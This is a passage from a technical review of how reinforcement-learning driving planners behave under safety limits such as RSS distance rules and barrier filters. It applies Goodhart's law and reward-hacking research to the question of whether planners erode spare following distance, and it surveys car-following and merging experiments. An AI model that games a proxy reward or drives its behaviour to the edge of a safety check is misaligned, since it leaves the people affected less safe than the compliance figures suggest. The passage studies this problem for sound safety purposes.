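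A planner should therefore settle at the minimum gap if its reward keeps rising as the gap shrinks to the minimum, no larger gap earns more reward, and the car either holds its gap precisely or loses little reward when the filter intervenes. If the constraint is active but the gap varies and breaches greatly reduce the reward, the planner should instead keep its gap in a narrow band just above the minimum, and that band should shift when the developer changes the limit.

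## Theory: Goodhart's law and fixed limits

Whether driving at the minimum gap is a problem depends on how good a proxy the distance rule is for what the developer cares about, mainly the risk of a crash. Goodhart's law describes how such proxies fail. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers start using it for control. A more familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

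A measurable stand-in of this kind is called a proxy, and a trained driving planner involves two. The distance rule stands in for crash risk, while the reward stands in for good driving as a whole. Training maximises the reward but treats the distance rule only as a limit.

### The four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and describes four ways this can happen.

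In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing cases with a high proxy value also selects for favourable noise. A car that changes lanes whenever its sensors measure a long enough opening will sometimes accept one that is too short. If short openings are more common than long ones, those measured at exactly the minimum will be shorter than that on average. The effect is usually small. If openings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 m and the sensor error has a standard deviation of 5 m, the average shortfall is half a metre.

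The extremal variant arises when optimisation moves a system into conditions where the proxy and the goal are related differently. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design range. This variant probably matters most for a distance rule, because the formula omits factors that have little effect when a car has room to spare. At 30 m/s, an extra 0.2 s of delay is harmless with 40 m of slack, but with no slack it causes a collision in the worst case.

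The causal variant occurs when someone acts on the proxy directly and weakens its connection to the goal. Suppose attentive human drivers both keep longer gaps and react sooner. Some of the safety that goes with long gaps then comes from attention, and an automated car that copies the gap does not gain that part. A rule that enforces the gap should still keep much of its value, because distance itself prevents crashes. However, thousands of cars driving at the minimum gap could change the traffic for which regulators chose that minimum. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in which building many windmills in one area can change the wind their builders relied on.

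The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires another agent with different goals. That agent could be other drivers, if they learned that an automated car always drops back when they cut in, or a manufacturer that argued for optimistic braking assumptions because they permit shorter gaps. Training a planner on a reward that favours short gaps can have much the same result, even though the planner has no aim of defeating the rule.

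El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails, where rare errors can be very large, favour the strong law. The error in a distance rule could well have a long tail, since the rule may be nearly right on most roads and badly wrong on black ice. However, their result concerns a measure that an optimiser keeps pushing higher, so it applies to a fixed limit only by analogy.

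### Why true reward can fall at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why training on an imperfect reward can help at first and then do harm. The explanation starts from the occupancy measure, which the proof of the boundary optimality theorem also uses. This measure records the time a policy spends on each combination of situation and action. If each of these times is a coordinate, every policy is a point. With two situations and two actions, each point has four coordinates, but they have to be consistent with one another, so all the possible points lie on a flat, two-dimensional shape.

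In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, the possible points form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional version of a polygon without dents. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same situation. Its walls are the limits of what any policy can do. For example, no policy can spend less than zero time on an action.

A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates:

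$$J_R(\pi) = \eta^{\pi} \cdot R$$

Here $\eta^{\pi}$ is the policy's point and $R$ lists the reward for each combination of situation and action. A reward function therefore acts as a direction, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward is the one that captures what the developer wants. Let θ be the angle between their directions, measured within the space the polytope occupies. If θ is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

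Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow the path of steepest ascent, which raises the proxy reward as fast as possible. Away from the walls, this path runs straight in the proxy direction. As long as θ is below 90°, the true reward also rises, by cos θ per unit of distance if both directions have length one.

Eventually the path hits a wall and has to turn. It then follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy reward, and from this point the true reward may fall. In two dimensions, let φ be the angle between the proxy direction and the outward perpendicular of the wall. Each unit of distance along the wall raises the proxy reward by sin φ. If the true direction leans to the same side of the proxy direction as the perpendicular does, the true reward changes by

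$$\sin(\varphi - \theta)$$

which is negative whenever θ is larger than φ. With φ at 30° and θ at 45°, the true reward rises by 0.71 per unit before the turn and falls by 0.26 per unit after it, while the proxy reward keeps rising by 0.5. With θ at only 20°, the true reward continues to rise after the turn, by 0.17 per unit.

In higher dimensions the path meets one wall after another. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next, because steepest ascent would have taken the steeper route earlier. The angle φ therefore shrinks, and true reward becomes more likely to fall as training continues.

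Karwowski and colleagues did not study safety constraints, but their geometric picture can include them. A cost budget limits another weighted sum of the coordinates, so it cuts off part of the polytope along a flat boundary. Once a planner reaches that boundary, training can still move it along the boundary, increasing reward while worsening anything the cost does not measure. A mask that forbids certain actions sets some coordinates to zero, which confines the planner to part of the polytope's surface. Within that part, training can still shift time from long permitted gaps to short ones.

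### Experiments, early stopping and later work

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small artificial problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew random rewards in pairs, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended in the other to make proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, from so little that the policy was almost random to nearly full optimisation. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it can't be used as an estimate for driving, but it shows that the effect doesn't require a specially constructed example.

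The remedy is to stop training before any plausible true reward could start to fall. The developer sets an upper bound on θ and stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below the sine of that bound times the length of the proxy vector. In the two-dimensional example, the gain after the turn is 0.5. A bound of 45° gives a threshold of 0.71, so training stops at the wall, while a bound of 20° gives a threshold of 0.34, so training continues.

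Early stopping prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also guarantees nothing if the real angle exceeds the developer's bound.

Published driving rewards suggest that the angle can be large. Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could evaluate, seven gave a higher total to a drive that crashes halfway than to leaving the car parked. They also calculated how often a planner could crash before each function scored it below a parked car. Even the lowest of these nine crash rates was 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers. A reward that penalises crashes this lightly gives a planner little incentive to keep spare distance.

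Later work has looked for less wasteful protection. The method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates how the policy's occupancy measure differs from that of a reference policy, then trains the policy on a worst-case reward constructed from that estimate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable optimiser of an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. The same kind of proxy can be useful if the optimiser's capability is limited enough. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the true reward may start to fall before the proxy reward levels off, so developers can't simply wait for that levelling off.

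### Attributes the reward leaves out

A reward can assign slack the wrong value or omit it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies omission in a model where the designer cares about several attributes of the world but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so raising one eventually requires lowering another, and each has a lowest possible value.

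They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its lowest value, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state could not have been final.

For a car with a hard safety envelope, slack (the gap beyond the required minimum) can't fall below zero. The result therefore implies that the car will drive at exactly the minimum gap if no reward term favors slack, even indirectly, and if giving up slack increases the reward. A reward for the flow of a whole lane meets both conditions. A reward for the car's own speed behind a steady leader barely meets the second, and a penalty for hard braking violates the first because it gives extra room some indirect value.

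Slack therefore shrinks when it competes with something the reward counts. Omitting slack from the reward is not enough to push it to zero, because a reward function gives no weight to outcomes it leaves out, as Knox and colleagues note. The size of the slack would then depend on the learning algorithm and on chance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that an omitted attribute ending at its lowest value "may not even be suboptimal". Their second theorem guarantees serious losses only if that lowest value is low enough and if pushing the world too far in any direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable.

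A hypothetical driving example shows how much the minimum matters. Let $x$ be progress and $y$ be following distance, in arbitrary units, with the resource limit $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$. The true value is $x + y$, but the reward includes only $x$.

| Minimum following distance | Following distance after training | Progress | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
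| 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |

The planner drives at the minimum margin in every row, yet in the third row it reaches the best possible true value. The other rows fall short because the minimum is too low or too high for a planner that always drives at it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the optimiser has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, increasing a suitably chosen proxy reward produces real gains. A developer could approximate this by requiring each new planner to keep at least as much slack as the previous one. Their other remedy is to revise the reward at regular intervals, which works only if someone notices what has deteriorated. Researchers behind eight publications told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. That process would probably catch a car driving in circles to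 collect reward, but it could easily miss a car with no slack, which may never crash in a simulator where the cars ahead brake as the envelope assumes.

### Why compliance says less after training

Two hypothetical fleets drive at 30 m/s under an envelope with a 39 m minimum gap. Gaps in the first fleet are normally distributed with a mean of 70 m and a standard deviation of 15 m, so about 98% of them comply. Training the second fleet with a reward for short gaps has brought every gap to within a metre above the minimum. All of its gaps comply, so it looks slightly safer than the first fleet when judged by compliance.

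If the cars take 0.8 s to respond instead of the 0.5 s the envelope assumes, the required gap rises to about 52 m. In the first fleet 89% of the gaps are still long enough, but in the second none are. Compliance was a good sign of safety in the first fleet because compliant cars had about 30 m to spare on average, although the rule never required it. Training removed that spare distance without reducing compliance.

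Fixed thresholds have changed behaviour in other fields too. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a poverty index whose scores were roughly normally distributed when a threshold was introduced. Over time, the scores shifted increasingly to one side of the threshold.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people respond to a published pass-or-fail rule. If a school counted the books in applicants' homes, for instance, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the model, people who would already pass change nothing, and people who would fail make the cheapest change that passes, provided it costs less than passing is worth. This explains why cases gather just above a threshold after moving up from below. A driving reward for short gaps also brings planners down to the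 limit from above, and this downward movement uses up the spare distance.

### Does the law apply to a constraint?

Arguably, none of this is Goodhart's law. The familiar version concerns a measure that becomes a target, but a planner behind an envelope is not rewarded for keeping its distance. The RSS minimum is also derived from assumptions about braking and response times rather than from an observed regularity, so its guarantee holds as long as those assumptions do, however strongly the reward favours a shorter gap. The designers also permitted driving at the limit, so using all the permitted space is acceptable if they set the limit correctly. An incorrect limit would be a design mistake made before any planner was trained.

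Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, however, is broader than the familiar version. In their formal model, the regulator sets a threshold and permits every state that reaches it, rather than maximising the measure. They consider this enough to produce the regressional and extremal effects. But a threshold alone would not make planners gather at it, because a minimum gap rules out only shorter gaps. Eliminating longer ones requires the reward. The combination of limit and reward resembles their adversarial variant, in which an agent pursues its own measure while taking the regulator's into account.

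Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the RSS guarantee with a statistical pattern. The objection is right about the guarantee, because optimisation cannot weaken the RSS proof. The pattern is that cars which rarely break the minimum also rarely crash, and training can undo it, as the two fleets illustrate. Goodhart's warning therefore applies to anyone who certifies planners by counting violations, since they rely on that pattern.

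Whether a limit is set correctly can also depend on how planners respond to it. Suppose the earlier toy reward, $-h - 4/h$, is the true value of a headway $h$, but the developer trains on $-h - 1/h$, which peaks at 1 s instead of 2 s. As training shortens the headway from 4 s to 2 s, the true value rises from −5 to −4. With a 2.64 s minimum, the planner stops at a true value of −4.16, before the true value starts to fall. With a 1.30 s minimum, it continues past the best headway and ends at −4.38, so the true value rises and then falls, as Karwowski and colleagues measured.

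A regulator could still have had good reasons to choose 1.30 s if planners normally followed at 2 s and needed shorter gaps only occasionally, such as when merging. Mobileye's researchers likewise meant their constraints for extreme cases, and permitted driving at the limit without intending it as the normal way to follow.

Raising the minimum would restore some distance, but it would also restrict planners that already behaved well. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) argues that stricter thresholds, meant to resist gaming, also make it harder for honest people who deserve to pass. A longer minimum gap would similarly stop a careful planner from briefly using a short gap to merge. The developer could keep the minimum and change the reward function so that it rewards slack above the minimum. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a hard constraint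 can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can, but its guarantee depends on the quantity it controls. A minimum gap controls only how close the car may come.

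## Training experiments on following distance

The direct test of whether an envelope sets a planner's following distance is to retrain the planner under a different limit and compare how far above the limit it stays. Each published car-following experiment does part of this. Some record only the smallest headway, and others record every headway but train without a limit. The most informative experiments either keep the limit and change the reward or remove the limit.

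### A half-second limit on a motorway ramp

In *Safe and Efficient CAV Lane Changing using Decentralised Safety Shields*, Hegde and Bouroche (2025) used a safety filter while training simulated cars to join a motorway from a ramp. The connected cars exchange their positions and speeds by radio, and all learn at once. Five times a second, each car's planner picks one of five actions: move left, move right, keep to the lane, speed up or slow down. A conventional controller turns that choice into acceleration and steering. Fifteen times a second, the filter checks the result and, where necessary, changes the speed by as little as possible to keep the headway to the car ahead at 0.5 s or more. It also cancels lane changes into gaps that are too short.

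At 28 m/s, this limit allows a gap of 14 m. The RSS formula requires about 35 m at that speed if the follower brakes at 6 m/s² and the other values match the earlier example. The gaps differ because a constant headway does not allow for a follower that brakes less hard than its leader. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, their braking distances cancel, and the follower needs only the distance it covers before it reacts. A headway of 0.5 s is then enough for a car that responds within half a second. Hegde and Bouroche expect connected cars to keep shorter headways than other vehicles. In their simulation, every car is connected, messages arrive without delay, and the cars know their own positions accurately.

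The reward has four terms: avoiding collisions, keeping a desirable speed, keeping a desirable headway, and merging without a long wait. Each car's reward is an average over the cars around it. Training ran for 20,000 episodes with three random seeds, in light traffic of two to six cars and in moderate traffic of four to eight. Hegde and Bouroche compared the result with an existing planner that had no filter, and tested the best policies over 100 new episodes.

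| Traffic | Safety filter | Average speed | Average number of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Yes | 28.36 m/s | 0 |
| Light | No | 27.70 m/s | 6.3 |
| Moderate | Yes | 26.54 m/s | 0 |
| Moderate | No | 27.32 m/s | 5 |

The filtered cars had no crashes and lost little or no speed. In moderate traffic they were 0.78 m/s, or about 3%, slower than the unfiltered cars, as expected if the limit kept them out of short gaps. In light traffic they were 0.66 m/s faster. A limit cannot improve on the best policy available without it, so the increase presumably came from the training, or from chance, with only three seeds. The filtered planner did learn sooner, reaching its best policy in light traffic after 13,200 episodes, compared with 19,800 without the filter. The speeds therefore don't show whether the limit was active.

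Hegde and Bouroche expected that in moderate traffic the policy would "push the CAVs [connected and autonomous vehicles] towards violating the time headway safety constraint" to earn more reward. Their evidence is a plot of the smallest headway at intervals during training. Without the filter, the smallest headway often fell below 0.5 s, and in collisions it became negative. With the filter, it never fell below 0.5 s. The unfiltered runs show that a planner trained on this kind of reward sometimes drives closer than the limit allows, so the filter must have prevented some of the planner's choices.

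The plot does not show how often that happened. Every 200 episodes, Hegde and Bouroche ran 20 test episodes and plotted the smallest headway of any car at any step. With 100 steps in an episode and four to eight cars, each point is the minimum of roughly 8,000 to 16,000 readings. One car squeezing in at the end of the ramp could bring that minimum down to the limit while all the others followed at two seconds.

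The smallest headways probably come from merging at the ramp. The cars start 50 m apart, which is 1.8 s at 28 m/s, and an episode lasts 20 seconds if each step is one of the planner's five decisions per second. To reach the limit by ordinary following, a car would have to close on its leader at an average of 1.8 m/s for the whole episode. Merging can produce a short headway much faster.

Even a full record of headways could not show whether the planner or the filter was holding the gap, because of the action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described. The reward does not penalize interventions, and Hegde and Bouroche do not report how often the filter intervened.

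### How fast the filter lets slack shrink

The filter relies on a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the limit, together with a rule about how quickly it may fall. For following, the function is the slack above the half-second minimum, less a small buffer:

$$h = d - \tau v - d_{\text{buf}}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $v$ is the car's own speed and $\tau$ is 0.5 s. The buffer is needed because the required distance grows as the car speeds up, so a speed that was safe for the old distance could leave the car slightly short of the new one. For a car that can accelerate at 5 m/s², the buffer is 17 cm.

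The rule compares each step with the one before:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_t$$

In each step, the slack $h$ may shrink by at most a fraction $\eta$ of its value, which ranges from none of it at $\eta = 0$ to all of it at $\eta = 1$. After $n$ steps, the slack must therefore be at least $(1-\eta)^n$ times its starting value, ignoring the buffer. Hegde and Bouroche set $\eta$ to 0.0325, after searching for a value that kept the cars within the limit and made the corrections smooth. At 15 steps a second, this lets the slack halve about every 1.4 seconds.

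Other developers let slack shrink much faster. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of adaptive cruise control (ACC) that included barrier filters allowing slack to fall by 20% every tenth of a second. The table shows the smallest slack each rule permits for a car that starts with 10 m.

| Time | 3.25% per step, 15 steps a second | 20% per step, 10 steps a second |
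|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 6.1 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 s | 3.7 m | 0.12 m |
| 5 s | 0.84 m | less than 1 mm |

With 10 m of slack, the faster rule allows a car to close on its leader at 20 m/s, while the slower rule limits it to about 4.9 m/s. In ordinary following, the faster rule therefore has little effect until the car is near the limit.

A filter of this kind can therefore intervene while the car still has plenty of room. With 5 m of slack, Hegde and Bouroche's cars may close on a leader at no more than about 2.4 m/s. If the planner proposes 4 m/s, the filter corrects it even though the car is still 5 m from the minimum following distance, so the number of interventions does not measure how often cars reach that minimum.

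However, the rule does not itself move a car towards the limit. A planner that keeps 10 m of slack satisfies the rule indefinitely. A planner that always proposes to close in will have about 7 cm of slack left after ten seconds, and will keep approaching the limit without reaching it. Even with the same filter and settings, the two cars settle at different distances because their planners differ.

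If no speed the car can reach in the next step would satisfy the rule, the optimisation that picks the corrected speed may break it at a heavy penalty. The guarantee therefore holds only if the car starts from a safe gap and the other cars behave no worse than the filter assumes.

### One limit and three driving styles

An earlier experiment in *Adaptive Autopilot* (Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues, 2024) compared three car-following planners trained with the same minimum headway of 1 s. Each planner was rewarded for copying a different style of human driving.

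Selvaraj and colleagues took their data from drone recordings of German motorways. They used a set of rules to label each driver's actions as aggressive if they were leading towards a headway of 1 s or less, normal if around 1.5 s, and conservative if at least 1.8 s. For each style, they trained a neural network to predict the acceleration such a driver would choose. The planner then earned up to one point at each step for matching the prediction, and lost up to one point for abrupt changes in acceleration.

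The reward has no term for distance, so a planner learns to prefer a particular gap only by copying the acceleration or braking that leads to it. About 73% of the aggressive actions were accelerations, which tend to close the gap, while 85% of the conservative actions were braking.

Training treated the limit as a cost weighted by a learned multiplier and gave the remaining weight to the reward. The three planners finished training with the following results, where headway is calculated from the difference between the two cars' positions.

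| Style | Most common headway among the human drivers | Headway of the trained planner | Error in copying the predicted acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Just below 1 s | Around 1 s | 0.282 m/s² |
| Normal | Between 1 and 1.5 s | Close to that of the human drivers | 0.043 m/s² |
| Conservative | Just below 2 s | Close to that of the human drivers | 0.013 m/s² |

The aggressive planner's multiplier was still above zero at the end of training. The other two planners gave more weight to the reward, because their preferred driving would not have broken the limit anyway. The theory of active constraints predicts this pattern.

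The copying errors suggest that the aggressive planner lost most of its reward for copying by staying within the limit. Under the reward formula, a steady error of 0.013 m/s² earns 0.95 of the possible point, an error of 0.043 earns 0.83, and an error of 0.282 earns approximately nothing. These are only rough equivalents because real errors vary from step to step.

Selvaraj and colleagues also trained a planner in the aggressive style with no limit, the extreme case of loosening it, and its headway fell to unsafe values. Together with the multiplier, this is good evidence that the limit kept the aggressive planner's headway at 1 s.

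The size of the effect is harder to judge because aggressive drivers most often keep a headway just below 1 s, so a planner that copied them perfectly would also spend much of its time near 1 s. A test with a limit of 1.6 s would better show whether the gap comes from the limit or from imitation. If it comes from the limit, the aggressive and normal planners should both settle near 1.6 s, while the conservative one should stay just below 2 s.

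The recordings are also short. Each covers 420 m of road, which a car at 30 m/s crosses in 14 seconds. To change its headway by half a second in that time, the planner would have to widen or narrow the gap to its leader by 15 m, at an average of more than 1 m/s. A planner that starts at a human driver's gap will therefore stay fairly close to it for much of the recording, even if it would eventually settle at a different one. Selvaraj and colleagues plot one recording for each style and report similar results for the other recordings, but do not give the distribution of headways across them.

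The aggressive planner did not treat 1 s as a hard minimum either. Selvaraj and colleagues describe it as braking smoothly once the headway had dropped below 1 s, then going back to copying the driver. The headway therefore moved above and below 1 s, which is normal for a method that weighs breaches against reward.

### When the reward sets the gap

A planner can also keep its headways within a narrow range without any limit. In *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a car-following planner on 938 recorded encounters from a Californian motorway and kept another 403 for testing. The lead car repeated its recorded motion, and the planner controlled the acceleration of the car behind.

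The reward gave equal weight to a headway term, a penalty for jerk and a penalty for a time-to-collision below seven seconds. Official advice on headway varies. Some American driving courses teach two seconds, Germany recommends 1.8 s and fines drivers below 0.9 s, and Swedish police use 1 s as the threshold for a fine. Zhu and colleagues therefore based the headway term on the recordings, using a log-normal curve that peaks at 1.26 s. Braoui and colleagues later adopted this curve with the same parameters.

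The trained planner always kept a headway between 1 and 2 s, while the human drivers in the same recordings ranged from nearly zero to 6 s. It was also less often in danger of a collision, with its time-to-collision falling below 5 s at some point in about 8% of encounters, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers.

The final reward suggests that the headways clustered more tightly than the range implies. The headway term peaks at 0.66 per step and falls to 0.57 at 1 s and 0.38 at 2 s. After training, the planner's total reward averaged about 0.64 per step. The other two terms can only subtract, so the headway term must have averaged at least that much. The planner therefore could not have spent more than about a tenth of its time at 2 s.

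Like Braoui and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues include the length of a vehicle in the headway. At 10 m/s, a headway of 1.26 s measured between front bumpers leaves a gap of 7.6 m behind a 5 m car, or about 0.76 s by the definition used for the RSS examples. The planner's gap at that speed would therefore be longer than Hegde and Bouroche's half-second limit, and their filter would make little difference in steady following.

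Later designs have kept this approach but changed the target. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the greatest gap reward at 1.5 s when the car is travelling fast and at 2 m when it is almost stationary. A target set only in seconds would reduce the gap to nearly zero in a traffic jam.

### A rewarded gap just outside a braking rule

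The gap favoured by the reward can also lie so close to the limit that it is hard to tell which of the two the planner follows. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* comes nearest to reporting a gap distribution for a planner trained under RSS. It describes a planner for city traffic with an override that applies full braking whenever the gap falls below

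$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_r T_r + \frac{v_r^2 - v_f^2}{2b}$$

where $v_r$ is the speed of the follower, $v_f$ is the speed of the leader, $T_r$ is a reaction time of 1.5 s and $b$ is a braking rate of 4 m/s². The study does not call this RSS, but it is the RSS formula for two cars that brake equally hard, with no acceleration during the response time.

The reward for distance peaks at 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel. When both cars have the same speed, the override distance is 1.5 seconds of travel, so the rewarded gap is 2 m longer at any speed. At 15 m/s, the speed limit in the study, the override begins at 22.5 m and the reward peaks at 24.5 m. This margin is smaller when a car is closing on its leader. At 15 m/s, the rewarded gap is shorter than the override distance if the leader is more than about 0.5 m/s slower.

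The planner trained on recorded and simulated lead vehicles, and the tests used 63 recorded lead vehicles from a junction in Athens. Two versions, trained with different learning algorithms, kept gaps close to the ones they were rewarded for and shorter than those of the human drivers. In one recording, after the lead vehicle braked and accelerated again, the planner returned to a gap of about 20 m, while the human driver settled at roughly twice that distance.

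In steady following, then, this planner's gap was probably only a few metres longer than the override's limit. The designers used 1.5 s for both the override's reaction time and the desired headway, so the most rewarding gap was close to the limit from the start. The planner could have ended up near the limit only because the reward favoured a gap there, so the small margin does not show that training pushed it towards the limit.

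The reward is also too flat near its peak to show which of the two mattered. At 15 m/s, moving from the peak to the override distance reduces the distance term by only 0.4%, while doubling the gap reduces it by 21%. The term discourages very long gaps but is almost the same with 2 m of slack as with none. Other parts of the reward, such as the penalties for abrupt acceleration, could easily determine where in that range the car drives.

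The published curves combine gaps at all speeds, including those in queues, so readers cannot calculate slack from them. The researchers could calculate it from their own records by subtracting $d_{\text{safe}}$ from the gap at every step. They could also retrain with a reaction time of 1 s in the override and see whether the planner still followed at 24.5 m at full speed.

### The search for slack under RSS

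A search found no study that trained a planner under the full RSS rules and reported slack or following gaps as a distribution. Lin and colleagues cite two likely candidates from 2024. In one, He and colleagues used RSS as a mask during both training and testing. In the other, Hu and colleagues combined RSS with lane-change models and reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues describe both as work on decision-making and mention no results on following distance.

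*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* uses a braking distance similar to RSS's to shape the reward and to choose which of up to 11 neural networks controls the car at a given moment. The planner reads the exact positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator, so it doesn't need to keep extra room for sensor error. The study's main results concern safety and efficiency.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a highway shield that enforces a fixed distance of 20 m. Their cars travel at 20 to 29 m/s, so 20 m is a headway of 1 s at the lowest speed and 0.69 s at the highest. They wanted to explain the shield to people, and for the highway they report the size of the shield and of the decision trees that explain it, but not the gaps that cars kept.

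Their method could still help measure slack. They define a situation as critical if the shield blocks some actions and permits others. The share of time a trained planner spends in critical situations would roughly indicate how close it drives to the limit. Rieder and colleagues plan to extend their explanations to the situations a trained planner visits most, which would require a similar record of how often it visits each one.

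Some measures based on RSS cannot reveal slack. *GENESIS-RL* (2024), a method for generating difficult driving situations, adds up how far the car falls short of a simplified RSS distance over 50 runs. A car exactly at the minimum and one 100 m beyond it both score zero. The simplified formula also leaves out the reaction time and assumes that both cars brake equally hard, so the required distance is zero whenever they have the same speed, even if one follows 1 m behind the other at 30 m/s.

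### Interventions as indirect evidence

How often a filter changes a planner's actions gives some information about slack. Zhou and colleagues, whose barrier filters allow slack to shrink quickly, tested 12 cruise controllers under a minimum gap of 3 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel. Eleven had learned from data and one followed a conventional formula. The researchers added a filter only after the controllers were complete, so the experiment shows how an envelope affects an existing planner, not what a planner learns from training inside one.

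Each of the 2,400 test runs lasted 50 seconds behind a leader that either braked or repeatedly stopped and started. The study's main filter, which adjusts its own margin as it drives, changed 6.6% of the actions on average, or about 3.3 seconds' worth in each run. A simpler barrier filter changed 8.1%. For most of each run, the controllers evidently did not try to follow more closely than the limit allowed. If they had, the filter would have had to correct them almost all the time once they reached the limit.

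For the rest of the time, the controllers may have kept well back, or they may have held a gap very near the limit without proposing to go below it. The intervention rate is the same in both cases.

One of the comparisons suggests that some cars did run along the limit for at least part of a run. Zhou and colleagues added a small safety margin to a filter and changed nothing else. They based the margin on the filter's own prediction errors, and it started at the equivalent of about 9 cm of gap. Runs without a breach rose from 1,993 to 2,102 out of 2,400. A margin of a few centimetres can make a difference only when a car is already within centimetres of the limit, so cars must have come that close in at least 109 runs. The result does not show how long they stayed there.

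A developer can learn more by looking at what the planner proposes before a filter changes it. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026) builds a barrier function into the reward and compares the resulting planner with two others, one penalised for short distances and the other for short times to collision. It then evaluates how strongly each planner would rely on a barrier filter added after training. A planner that has learned to drive at the minimum gap should need the filter much more often than one that has learned to keep its distance. For cars trained with a filter in place, the same check would show whether the planner or the filter was keeping them at the minimum gap.

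## Training experiments on lane changes and merging

A planner controls one gap continuously in car following, but in a lane change it chooses when to move over and can wait for a longer opening if waiting doesn't reduce its reward too much. The car needs enough room to both its new leader and the car that will now be behind it.

### Two gaps and who has to brake

A car that changes lanes can restore a short front gap by slowing down, but if the rear gap is too short, the driver behind has to do most of the braking. Suppose a car moves over at 25 m/s in front of one doing 30 m/s and holds its speed, and the driver behind takes 0.7 s to react. With a rear gap of 14 m, gentle braking at 1.2 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact. With 7 m, close to the median gap that drivers left when they cut in ahead of Waymo's cars, the driver behind has to brake three times as hard. With 5 m, the driver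 has to make an emergency stop, braking at more than 8 m/s².

Many driving rewards include the planner's own speed, jerk and collisions, but not the braking it causes in other vehicles. A penalty for the planner's own hard braking therefore discourages short following distances much more than short rear gaps. In theory, the limit on the rear gap should be active more often than the limit on the front gap.

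A rule for lane changes also has to specify when each gap must be safe. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) permits a truck to change lanes only if it passes three checks. The gap to its current leader must stay safe until the truck has completely left the lane. The gap to the new leader must be safe when the truck enters the target lane and again when the manoeuvre ends. The gap to the vehicle behind in the target lane must be safe at entry. A truck 2.5 m wide moving sideways at 1 m/s occupies both lanes for 2.5 seconds. In that time, a following vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster than the truck closes the gap by 12.5 m unless it brakes.

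Wang's *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* limits how hard a lane change may make the car behind brake. The rule assumes that the driver behind reacts after 0.7 s and then brakes at 1.2 m/s², and the gap must never fall below an RSS-type minimum throughout. In one example, the gap to the car behind is 55 m when the lane change ends, well above the minimum at that moment. It then shrinks until it just meets the minimum 3.5 s later, so the rule would have forbidden a shorter starting gap.

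### Merging planners and the gaps they accept

In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to join a motorway under both a cost budget and a shield. The simulated car starts 80 m before a 70 m merging zone, and vehicles start at 17 to 27 m/s. At each decision, the planner's reward rises by 0.1 if its speed is close to the traffic's average and falls by 0.5 if it isn't. The reward also includes fixed amounts for safety and for completing the merge, but nothing for a longer gap. The planner makes two decisions a second, so slowing down to wait for a better opening can reduce its reward by 1.2 points per second.

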